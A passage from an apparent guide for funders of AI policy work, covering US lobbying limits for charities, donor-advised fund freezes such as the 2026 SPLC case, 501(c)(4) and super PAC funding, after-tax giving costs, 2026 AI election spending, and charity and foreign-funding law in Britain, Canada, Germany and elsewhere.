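Many foundations do not use the freedom the two routes give them. Their standard grant agreements forbid the grantee to spend any of the money on lobbying. The law requires this ban in a grant under expenditure responsibility, but not in an ordinary grant to a public charity. Using one form for every grantee saves a foundation's lawyers some work, but it also prevents public charities from using general support to lobby.

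If $2.9 million of a charity's $3 million income comes with this clause, the charity can spend only $100,000 on lobbying, although the 501(h) scale would allow $300,000. Raising the limit in the tax code would not let it lobby more, because its contracts set the lower limit.

Legal cost is one reason for the caution. A lawyer may take as long to check the budget of a $50,000 project as that of a $5 million one, so the cost is proportionally highest for small experimental grants. A programme officer with many applications may choose one that raises no questions. Trustees may also face tax and bad publicity if a grant goes wrong, but nobody penalises them for rejecting a good project. The personal tax is a weak reason for refusing, though. The initial tax is at most $10,000 per grant for all the managers together, and a manager who gives a lawyer all the facts and relies on a reasoned written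 opinion will ordinarily owe nothing.

Some foundations have a better reason for the clause. If they expect hostile officials to examine their grants, they may want to show that none of their money paid for lobbying. It is hard to tell how much work on AI the clause has prevented, because grant agreements are mostly private and a charity that knows a funder's terms may never propose the lobbying. Funders could easily test this by removing the clause from general support grants to public charities and watching what grantees do. They could also ask every applicant for a budget with a separate line for lobbying, so that the project route becomes standard practice.

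### How three sponsors stopped grants to one charity

A donor who uses a donor-advised fund avoids most of these rules, but cannot take the money back if the sponsor refuses a grant. According to an investigation by ProPublica, sponsors controlled more than $327 billion in 2024, and about a quarter of all giving by individuals in the US passes through them. ProPublica is a nonprofit newsroom that has received donations through the three sponsors it investigated.

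Those three, Vanguard Charitable, Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360, began as offshoots of large investment companies (Charles Schwab in the case of DAFgiving360). In spring 2026 they stopped all grants to the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation in Alabama that tracks extremist groups. This well-documented case, though unrelated to AI, shows how a sponsor can block grants that donors want to make to a charity the IRS still recognises.

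On 21 April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the SPLC on 11 counts of wire fraud, false statements to a bank and conspiracy to commit money laundering. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Charges Southern Poverty Law Center for Wire Fraud*, the organisation paid more than $3 million of donors' money between 2014 and 2023 to people associated with the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi parties and similar groups. Prosecutors allege that it deceived its donors about this and hid the payments behind fictitious entities. The SPLC says it was paying informants to monitor these groups and needed the entities to protect the informants' identities, as News From The States reported. It pleaded not guilty.

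The three sponsors acted within days. Other giving platforms did not follow, according to Just Security's *If Federal Courts Don’t Trust Trump’s DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?*. The SPLC had received $20 million through the three sponsors over the previous three years. In 2025, about 7% of its contributions came through them.

Vanguard Charitable told ProPublica that it pauses payments whenever an organisation faces formal charges. It called this a "procedural pause" under objective criteria, and "not a value judgment". Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360 have more discretion, because their policies let them stop grants when a government or law enforcement agency investigates a charity. DAFgiving360 said that it assesses each case thoroughly and applies its policies consistently, whatever a charity's politics. Fidelity Charitable declined to comment on individual charities. Deone Powell,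 a former general counsel of Vanguard Charitable, said that sponsors are protecting their own reputations.

ProPublica compared the freeze with how Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360 had treated other charities in trouble, and found that several had continued to receive grants.

| Charity | Official action | Sponsors that kept paying |
|---|---|---|
| Providence Health and Services | Washington State sued in 2022 over bills to low-income patients; Providence agreed to $150 million in refunds and debt relief, admitting no wrongdoing | Fidelity Charitable, DAFgiving360 |
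| Grand Canyon University | Federal lawsuit and $38 million fine over its advertising and sales calls; the government later dropped both | Fidelity Charitable, DAFgiving360 |
| Idea Public Schools | Texas investigated lavish spending from 2021 to 2024, then put the network into a conservatorship | Fidelity Charitable |
| VDARE Foundation, which ran a white nationalist website | New York began investigating misuse of charitable assets in 2022 and sued in 2025 | DAFgiving360, which later removed it |

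At least 20 universities under federal investigation also remained on the lists that Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360 show their donors.

These comparisons do not prove political bias. ProPublica found no evidence of it, and the charities the sponsors had removed came from across the political spectrum. The cases in the table were also civil or regulatory, and a sponsor could reasonably take a criminal charge of defrauding donors more seriously. Vanguard Charitable's rule makes that distinction. But the other two sponsors' policies cover investigations too, and neither has explained why some investigations lead to a freeze and others don't.

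The charities usually can't find out either. ProPublica identified 22 nonprofits that Fidelity Charitable had once funded and no longer listed. Of the seven that replied to its questions, four said they had received no explanation or an unclear one. In August the SPLC still did not know why the sponsors had acted or whether it could be reinstated, according to a source familiar with the matter. Vanguard Charitable says it denies less than half a percent of donors' recommendations, but that figure could leave out donors who never recommend a charity because they learn it is ineligible.

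Sixteen Democratic state attorneys general urged the sponsors to reconsider. In their letter, the Minnesota Attorney General's *Donor-Advised Fund Restrictions Affecting Southern Poverty Law Center* (2026), they argued that the freeze could help politically motivated investigations "suppress, chill, or dismantle organizations". They received no reply. A group of donors and foundations made a similar request in the Democracy Alliance's *Major Donors, Donor Networks and Foundations Call on Fidelity, Vanguard*.

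Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, told ProPublica that sponsors should probably rely on the IRS's list of eligible charities. The IRS has to investigate before it revokes an exemption, and the charity can appeal. But this process is slow, and a sponsor that waited for it might keep sending donors' money to a charity that was defrauding them. A sponsor could reduce that harm without freezing grants indefinitely, for example by giving its reasons, reviewing the decision on a fixed date and letting the charity respond.

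In August Judge Emily Marks refused to dismiss the criminal case as a vindictive prosecution, finding that the SPLC had not produced the required evidence (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Prosecutors then charged a former executive, Heidi Beirich, over the payments (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Department charges former Southern Poverty Law Center executive in fraud*). The new indictment raised the total to 14 counts, and both defendants have pleaded not guilty. Marks moved the trial from 5 October to 1 February 2027 because Beirich needed more time to prepare. The SPLC had asked for a separate, earlier trial, citing the sponsors' freeze. Marks called the consequences of the unresolved indictment "regrettable" but not serious enough to justify splitting the case, according to a longstanding critic of the SPLC (O’Neil, 2026, *Judge Rejects Leftist Group’s Motion to Sever Its Case From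 Former CFO*). The charges were still pending in early November, when *SPLC was suspected of more crimes than current charges show* (Crozier, 2026) described other allegations that the Justice Department had reviewed.

### The risk for groups that work on AI

None of the charities that ProPublica named works on AI, so the case shows what sponsors can do but not how often AI groups will face it. An indictment is enough to trigger a freeze at Vanguard Charitable, and an investigation may be enough at the other two. Groups that oppose AI-enabled power concentration may criticise the officials who can open an investigation. Those that support whistleblowers also handle confidential information from AI companies, and a prosecutor could accuse them of receiving trade secrets. Even if every donor thought the accusation absurd, the group could lose access to their accounts until the case ended, which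 for the SPLC will take at least nine months.

A large organisation can survive losing 7% of its contributions, but a new AI group might get half its budget from two or three people with accounts at the same sponsor. If that sponsor froze grants to it, the group might have to close before trial. Such dependence could become more common as employees of AI companies put their shares into donor-advised funds.

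Donors can reduce this risk in advance. They can ask a sponsor what it does when a charity is investigated, and choose one that waits for a conviction or an IRS decision before freezing grants. The law also allows a sponsor to transfer an account's balance to another sponsor. One Fidelity Charitable donor, a retired executive of its parent company, told ProPublica that she planned to move hers because of the SPLC decision. Donors can also keep some of their giving outside these accounts. An indictment does not by itself stop a private foundation or an individual from giving to a charity that still has its exemption, so a group with several kinds of donor could continue to pay its staff and lawyers during a freeze.

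## Paying for political work without a charity

Individuals can pay for the lobbying and election work that charities and foundations can't, but they get no tax deduction and often have to give under their own names. Suppose the former government lawyer's bill on audits for secret loyalties reaches Congress, and its sponsor faces a difficult re-election. A donor could pay a 501(c)(4) to lobby for the bill, pay a super PAC to advertise for the sponsor, or give to the sponsor's own campaign.

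### What each recipient can do

A 501(c)(4) may support candidates as well as lobby, as long as supporting candidates is not its "primary" activity. Organisations usually take this to mean that it must account for less than half of their spending, according to *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy.

Some advertisements that help a candidate may not count as election work. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements praising Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asking voters to call him about AI. The advertisements did not tell anyone how to vote, so they do not necessarily meet the IRS's definition of political activity. A charity that ran the same advertisements shortly before an election would be taking a much larger risk.

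An ordinary PAC can give money to candidates but can accept only small contributions. Anthropic formed one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. It takes voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A super PAC can accept contributions of any size, but it must spend the money without coordinating with candidates. Federal contractors may not contribute to either kind of PAC.

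A person can give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. Thing of Things' *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025), a blog post for donors who try to do as much good as possible, argues that such a donation achieves more than the same amount given to an outside group, because candidates pay lower advertising rates and can plan a single campaign around their own polling. The limit also means that Dustin Moskovitz can give a candidate no more than a well-paid engineer can, so one large funder cannot replace many individual donors.

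| Recipient | What it can do | Federal limit on one person's gift | Donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) | Lobby without limit; do some election work | None | Usually private |
| PAC | Give to candidates | $5,000 a year | Public |
| Super PAC | Spend on elections independently of candidates | None | Public |
| Candidate | Run a campaign | $3,500 per election | Public |

Candidates and both kinds of PAC must report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the reports. A 501(c)(4) generally does not have to name its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the public record shows the 501(c)(4) as the donor, not the people who funded it.

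### How a charity and a 501(c)(4) share staff

When the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit in *Regan*, it noted that the organisation could still lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. A charity and its affiliate can share many of the same people, but they must be separate legal bodies with their own bank accounts and records. Their boards can overlap, although including some different members makes it easier to show that each body makes its own decisions.

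The charity must not subsidise the 501(c)(4)'s political work. Suppose a policy director costs the charity $150,000 a year and spends 30% of their time on the 501(c)(4)'s campaign for the audit bill. The director records those hours, and the 501(c)(4) pays the charity $45,000, plus its share of the rent and other overheads. If the 501(c)(4) uses the charity's mailing list, it pays the market price. A written agreement usually sets out these terms.

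The charity can also make grants to the 501(c)(4). A grant restricted to research does not use up the charity's lobbying allowance, but an unrestricted grant can count as the charity's own lobbying. Neither kind of grant may fund election work. If the 501(c)(4) endorses the bill's sponsor, its staff must do that work in hours the 501(c)(4) pays for and keep the endorsement off the charity's website.

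### What the lost deduction costs

A donor can compare giving to a charity with giving to a 501(c)(4) by working out how much each gift costs after tax. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to a charity in 2026. Two new rules reduce the deduction. One makes the portion of giving up to 0.5% of the donor's income non-deductible, as the law firm Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA* explains. The other, in section 68 of the tax code (*Overall limitation on itemized deductions*), cuts itemised deductions by 2/37 for donors with very high incomes.

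The calculation is:

1. The donor cannot deduct the first 0.5% of income: $5 million × 0.5% = $25,000.
2. This leaves a deduction of $975,000.
3. Section 68 removes 2/37 of that, or $52,703, leaving $922,297.
4. At the top tax rate of 37%, the deduction saves $341,250.
5. The gift therefore costs the donor $1 million − $341,250 = $658,750.

The steps are in this order because the statute applies the 2/37 cut after any other limit on a deduction. The cut is 2/37 of the donor's itemised deductions or of their income above the start of the 37% bracket, whichever is smaller. That bracket starts at $640,600 for a single person in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026), so this donor's deductions are the smaller amount. The cut therefore reduces the value of each deducted dollar from 37 cents to 35.

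The donor could instead give the same $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). The charity would receive about 52% more than that, so the 501(c)(4) is the better choice only if each dollar does at least 1.52 times as much good there. If the donor has already given $25,000 to charity that year, they have used up the 0.5% exclusion, and giving another $1 million to charity would cost them $650,000. State income tax deductions can reduce the cost further.

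Smaller donors may lose no tax deduction by choosing a 501(c)(4) over a charity. Someone who itemises and has an income of $300,000 gets no deduction for giving $1,500 to charity, because the gift falls within the 0.5% exclusion. People who do not itemise can deduct up to $1,000 of gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a married couple.

#### Gifts of shares

The difference is larger for donors whose wealth is in shares that have risen in value. Suppose the same donor bought listed shares for almost nothing more than a year ago, and they are now worth $1 million. If the donor sold them, they would owe about 23.8% in federal tax on the gain and keep $762,000. If they give the shares to a public charity instead, nobody pays that tax, and the donor still deducts the full market value, which saves them $341,250. The gift costs them $762,000 − $341,250 = $420,750.

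A donor who gives shares to a 501(c)(4) gets no deduction but avoids the tax on the gain. The 501(c)(4) can usually sell the shares tax-free, but may owe some tax if it also spends money on elections. Each $1 million of shares costs the donor $762,000, so for $420,750 they could give about $552,000 of shares. Giving shares to a super PAC or a candidate does not avoid the tax, because the tax code treats the donor as having sold them.

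| What the donor gives | Cost of giving a charity $1 million | What a 501(c)(4) gets for the same cost | What a super PAC gets for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $658,750 | $658,750 | $658,750 |
| Shares that cost almost nothing | $420,750 | About $552,000 | $420,750 |

These figures assume that the donor would otherwise have sold the shares. A donor who planned to keep them until death would not have paid tax on the gain, because heirs can generally sell inherited shares without owing tax on gains made before the donor's death. For that donor, the comparison is closer to the one for cash.

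Employees of AI companies often hold shares that cost them very little, so they have a strong financial reason to give to charities. For the same personal cost, a charity would receive 1.8 times as much as a 501(c)(4) and 2.4 times as much as a super PAC. Employees can avoid part of this penalty on political giving by donating their shares to charities and paying for political work from their salaries. They have to plan this in advance, because they cannot take money back out of a donor-advised fund to spend on politics.

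### The AI field's political organisations

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. A public charity with a budget of $3.2 million could have spent as much within its 501(h) allowance, so groups like this seem to be limited more by money than by law. In October 2025, the fund was one of several AI policy groups with 501(c)(4)s looking for funding, according to a list quoted in the online forum post *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025). Eevee argued that individuals should fund these groups because large foundations can more easily support charities.

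Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress for AI safeguards, was in a better position because it had received large grants from Coefficient Giving for both its charity and its 501(c)(4). Coefficient is generally cautious about political grants, but it does make some.

Public First Action is much larger. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded it in late 2025. It is linked to one super PAC that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats and one that supports both. By the end of June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of this and another $20 million in July.

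Anthropic (2026) said neither of its gifts could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Many news outlets had assumed the first gift would pay for campaign advertisements. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

A gift that can't be spent on elections can still raise the amount a group may spend on them. Suppose Public First Action has to keep election work below half of its total spending. If it spends only $60 million from other donors, almost $30 million of that could go to elections. If it also spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, its total rises to $100 million, and it could spend almost $50 million of the other donors' money on elections.

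Executives and employees can give to super PACs as individuals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five employees gave more than $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4) by October. AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

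Leading the Future is the main network on the other side. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation under a single national law that would override state laws. Such a law could cancel an audit requirement that a charity had spent years persuading a state to adopt. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors.

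None of these totals measures spending on AI-enabled power concentration. Public First Action, for example, also campaigns on child safety, jobs and exports to China. But the same legislators would vote on audits of AI systems for secret loyalties or limits on police use of AI, and whether they are willing to oppose AI companies may depend on who will support them at the next election.

### The 2026 midterm elections

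AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures that Stan took from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

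The two networks then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed FEC records in late October and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. The network had just over $20 million left after the elections.

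Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Most Republicans in close races who were backed by either side of the AI dispute lost, so the national swing probably explains their losses better than AI policy does. Hashim (2026) likewise concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

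A super PAC's win rate is also a poor measure of its influence, because the PAC can choose candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to Tomorrow Together, a PAC that supports AI regulation and won all six races it spent money on. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported this result in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, but said it was unclear how much AI had affected the congressional elections.

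Money might affect what candidates are willing to say more than it affects who wins. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating because he feared a rich industry group would frighten politicians into silence about AI. If he is right, a super PAC could change policy by threatening to spend, and an opposing fund could help by making the threat less frightening. Election results would not show either effect. A better test would compare legislators' votes on AI bills before and after a super PAC entered a race in their state.

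### What public donation records cost donors and candidates

Anyone, including officials who hire staff, can look up political donations. Thing of Things advises readers not to donate if they would be willing to work in the Trump administration, because a record of gifts to Democrats may count against them. This is a particular problem for people working against power concentration, because officials who refuse improper orders are one of the checks they are trying to preserve. An expert who donates to a candidate may lose the chance to become such an official. A gift to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies carries less of this risk.

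Disclosure can also harm the candidate. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and pandemic prevention, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Flynn lost the Democratic primary to Andrea Salinas, winning about 18% of the vote to her total of about 37%. Thing of Things suggests that voters may have seen him as an out-of-touch "crypto candidate". But Flynn was also a newcomer running against an experienced state legislator, and it is unclear how he would have done without the money.

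A government accountability group said the super PAC DREAM NYC was close enough to Bores's campaign to raise concerns about illegal coordination, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Bores told Sledge that the spending in his race had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His loss is weak evidence that his backers harmed him, since Leading the Future also spent millions to defeat him.

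Disclosure can also restrain people who might concentrate power. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to Curi. If he had given through a 501(c)(4) that kept its donors' names private, OpenAI's employees might not have found out and objected.

### Should a 501(c)(4) name its donors?

Transformer criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors. Public First Action was demanding transparency from AI companies at the time, and Leading the Future had disclosed all of its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given $500,000 to the network's PACs under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". It is common and generally legal, but voters who don't know who is paying cannot judge whether a small group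 is gaining influence over their representatives.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke FEC disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation.

Donors may need privacy to protect themselves from the people they oppose. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to make the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, give the state its membership list, because members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their largest donors. California said it needed the names to investigate fraud, but it rarely used them for this, and it had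 accidentally published nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor forms.

These cases do not establish a right to fund elections anonymously. The court upheld disclosure rules for campaign money in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) because voters have an interest in knowing who is trying to influence them. It allowed for exemptions where donors could show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. Donors therefore have the strongest argument for privacy when they fund research, lawsuits and lobbying that might anger an official, and the weakest when they fund super PACs, as they did with the money Public First Action passed to its own.

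Research on whether disclosure deters donors is mixed. In a survey experiment, Raymond La Raja (2014, *Political Participation and Civic Courage*) found that some people gave less, or nothing, when they learned that their donation would be public. The effect was stronger for people whose friends and neighbours held different political views. Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer (2016, *In the Shadows of Sunlight*) used donation records from state elections between 2000 and 2008 to compare states that had made donations more visible with states that had not. They found that on average less than one donor per candidate stopped giving. Donors with unusual political views were no more likely to stop than others.

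The second study is better evidence about what most donors do, because it measured actual giving. But neither study included people like an AI researcher deciding whether to give $500,000 to a group that opposes both their employer and the government. A few such donors can provide most of a group's budget, so the group could suffer a serious loss even if the average effect is very small. A 501(c)(4) also gives donors only partial privacy. It no longer has to send their names to the IRS, but it must keep a record of them, which a court could order it to hand over or an employee could leak.

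A 501(c)(4) could answer most of Transformer's criticism by keeping election money in a separate account and publishing the names of everyone who gives to that account. Donors who only wanted to fund lobbying could stay anonymous. Disclosure would probably reduce election donations, and comparing how much each account receives would give a rough idea of how much donors value their privacy.

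## Charity law outside the United States and limits on foreign money

Charities in England and Wales face no fixed limit on how much they spend on campaigning. They may campaign for a change in the law if it helps them achieve their charitable purposes, but changing the law cannot itself be one of those purposes. The rule affects a lot of work on AI governance, because many of the field's researchers and some of its funders are in Oxford and London.

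### Political purposes in English law

Judges created the rule that a trust for political objects cannot be charitable. Lord Parker, one of the judges in *Bowman v Secular Society* (1917), explained the rule in a case where a dead man's relatives failed to stop his estate from going to a group that promoted secularism. Every charity must benefit the public, he reasoned, and a court has no means of judging whether a proposed change in the law would do so.

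*McGovern v Attorney General* (1982) concerned a trust that Amnesty International had set up to free prisoners of conscience, end torture and research human rights. Mr Justice Slade held that a purpose is political if it is to support a political party, change the law, or reverse a government's policy or decisions, in Britain or abroad. The research would have been charitable by itself, but the whole trust failed because all of a charity's purposes must be charitable. Parliament later added the advancement of human rights to the list of charitable purposes but did not change the rule on political purposes.

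The Charity Commission, which registers and regulates charities in England and Wales, explains the rule in its guidance CC9. A charity may brief members of parliament, organise petitions and ask supporters to write to ministers. It may put all its resources into this for a time, as long as political activity does not become the reason it exists, but it must never support a party or candidate.

The campaign group ControlAI argues on its *Superintelligent AI* web page that prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI can prevent human extinction. A group whose constitution gave that prohibition as its purpose could not be a charity, however careful its research, because its aim would be to change the law. Rewording the purpose as education would not necessarily help. In *Southwood v Attorney General* (2000), the Court of Appeal refused charitable status to a project that aimed to teach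 the public that disarmament was the way to peace, because the court could not judge whether that was true.

Going to court to enforce existing rights is safer. In *Human Dignity Trust v Charity Commission* (2014), a tribunal ruled that a group that helps people in other countries challenge laws against homosexuality was a charity, because it was upholding rights that those countries' constitutions or treaties already protected.

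| Stated purpose | Likely result |
|---|---|
| To secure a law against superintelligent AI | Political, so not a charity |
| To convince the public that such a law is necessary | Probably political |
| To educate the public about the risks of AI and the ways to govern it | Charitable |
| To protect human rights, including by suing police forces that misuse AI | Charitable |

An educational charity can still support a bill. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government declined (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). A charity that studies AI risk could brief all of those lawmakers and spend most of its budget that year on the bill. Its trustees would need to show how the ban served its educational purpose, and the charity would need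 other work to return to after the vote.

A group that exists only to win the ban can instead form a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Only election law limits the company's campaigning, and it does not need the Commission's approval, but its donors lose tax relief. Suppose someone in England with enough income taxed at 45% wants a charity to receive £1 million. They give £800,000, the charity claims £200,000 from the government through Gift Aid, and the donor gets £250,000 back through their tax return. The gift costs them £550,000. A campaign company would receive only £550,000 for the same personal cost, so the charity gets about 1.8 times as much. Charitable foundations can pay for the company's research, but not for its campaign.

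Some groups therefore run a charity and a company side by side, much as American groups pair a charity with a 501(c)(4). The Commission is usually mild with charities that come close to breaking the rules. After Oxfam posted a mock film poster about poverty and austerity in 2014, a Conservative MP complained that it was party political. The Commission found that Oxfam had not intended this but should have done more to avoid giving that impression. Such an inquiry might still be a burden for a small AI charity, since its director would probably have to answer it personally.

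### Canada and Germany

Canada inherited the English rule on purposes, but it also used to limit how much charities could spend on political activities. The Canada Revenue Agency told charities to keep these activities to about 10% of their resources, and from 2012 it audited dozens of charities' political activities. The charity Canada Without Poverty sued, and in July 2018 an Ontario court ruled that the limit violated freedom of expression. Parliament removed the limit that December. A Canadian charity can now put all its resources into public policy work that furthers its charitable purpose, as long as it doesn't support or oppose a party or candidate.

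Germany became stricter at almost the same time. German tax law lists the purposes that qualify for public-benefit status, and AI regulation isn't among them. Attac, a network that campaigns against aspects of globalisation, had relied on "popular education" to justify campaigns on taxes and banking. In January 2019 the Federal Fiscal Court ruled that political education must be open-minded and cannot be used to press an organisation's own demands. Attac lost its status, and the campaign network Campact lost its status later that year. A 2022 finance ministry circular allows charities to comment occasionally on political subjects outside their purposes, which protects a sports club that speaks out against racism but gives little protection to a full-time campaign.

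A German group that works on AI-enabled power concentration could qualify as a charity through research or consumer protection, and could lobby in support of that work. But moving from research on police AI to a general campaign against the interior minister's surveillance policy would be risky. The same move would be much safer in Canada if the group could connect the campaign to its charitable purpose.

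### Countries that restrict foreign money

Governments that use AI for surveillance can also stop foreign donors from funding investigations of that surveillance. For example, a government could block an American foundation from paying a local group to document how police use facial recognition.

In India, the group would need registration or prior permission from the Home Ministry under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act. The ministry can suspend or cancel registrations and has cancelled thousands. News publishers, political parties and organisations "of a political nature" cannot accept foreign money. Amendments in 2020 stopped recipients from passing foreign money to other groups, so a large charity in Delhi can no longer distribute a foreign foundation's grant among small groups in other states. The amendments also capped administrative costs at 20% of foreign money, which is difficult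 for research and legal groups that mostly pay salaries. The Centre for Policy Research, one of the country's best-known think tanks, lost its registration in January 2024.

China's law on overseas NGOs, in force since 2017, puts the police in charge of regulating them. A foreign foundation must either register an office with the approval of an official Chinese sponsor or file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Chinese organisations may not take money from a foreign group that has done neither. The law also forbids foreign groups to fund political activities. A foundation could fund a conference on AI safety at a Chinese university under this law, but no official sponsor is likely to approve a study of police surveillance in Xinjiang.

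A 2012 Russian law required groups that received foreign money and engaged in "political activity" to register as foreign agents. Since December 2022 the government has been able to apply the label to anyone it considers under foreign influence, even if they received no money. People with the label must attach it to everything they publish and cannot teach children or hold public office. The government has applied it to critics of AI surveillance, including Roskomsvoboda, a digital rights group that campaigned against facial recognition in Moscow. A separate law lets prosecutors declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", after which Russians who fund it or work with it risk prison. Prosecutors declared the Open Society Foundations undesirable in 2015.

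In Georgia, a 2024 law required groups that got more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". In 2025 parliament added a foreign-agents law with prison sentences of up to five years, and began to require government approval for foreign grants. Police in the capital, Tbilisi, used facial recognition to identify and fine protesters who blocked roads. A foreign foundation that wanted to fund a study of those cameras in Georgia would need approval from the government that operates them.

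Evidence from Ethiopia suggests that such laws can be very effective. A 2009 law banned human rights work by groups that received more than 10% of their money from abroad. *Who Survived?* (2015), by Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash, found that most local human rights groups disappeared, while many development groups survived by relabelling their work. Ethiopia had few domestic donors who could replace the money. India has many more, and its Internet Freedom Foundation, which tracks police facial recognition, raises its money from Indians. But rich Indians who depend on government licences and contracts may be unwilling to fund such work.

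#### Working from outside

Some foundations fund groups in exile. A Russian group that moves to Berlin or Vilnius can take their money openly, but its sources are still in Russia and may be prosecuted for helping it. The group must also comply with the charity law of its new country, including the Attac ruling if it moves to Germany.

Researchers abroad can sometimes get evidence without a local partner. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of an app used by police in Xinjiang and reverse-engineered it with a security firm. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the app prompted officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. The app provided far stronger evidence than interviews alone could have, but a foundation cannot count on obtaining such a copy when it plans a grant budget.

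Lawyers can take cases against a country to an international court while the court still has jurisdiction over it. Police in Moscow used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The court could hear the case because the events took place before Russia left the European human rights convention in September 2022, but it can't hear similar cases about arrests made in Russia since then.

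Donors also pay for tools such as encrypted messaging and software that gets around censorship. Funding these tools requires no office or registered partner in the country, and one grant can help people in many places. The tools can protect messages but don't stop street cameras from recording faces. Some funders, including Tallinn's, avoid grants to groups in such countries altogether.

### Who must register in the United States

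Georgia's ruling party presented its 2025 law as a copy of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. FARA does not ban foreign money, but it requires agents of a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department, report their activities and payments, and label the material they distribute. Deliberate violations can bring up to five years in prison.

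A foreign principal need not be a government. It can be a foreign company or private individual, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). Four kinds of work for one can trigger registration, according to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

- political activities
- public relations or political consulting
- raising or distributing money
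- representing the principal before US officials

King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century* says that an agent can be unpaid, and can be acting for an American organisation that a foreign principal supervises or funds. Covington's *FARA* (2026) warns that the law, read literally, could cover some routine work of charities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

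But a grant alone does not make the recipient an agent. The funder must also give an order, make a request, or exercise some direction or control. This matters in AI safety because two of the field's most important donors, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, are not American. If Tallinn gives general support to a US group that has already decided to lobby for AI audits, the group is still acting for itself. If he asks it to persuade a particular senator to sponsor a bill, and it agrees, it may have become his agent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's usual procedure, in which groups describe their own plans and then receive general support, therefore offers some protection. A separate law bars foreign nationals from funding US elections unless they are permanent residents, so a 501(c)(4) that takes money from a foreign donor must keep it out of its election work.

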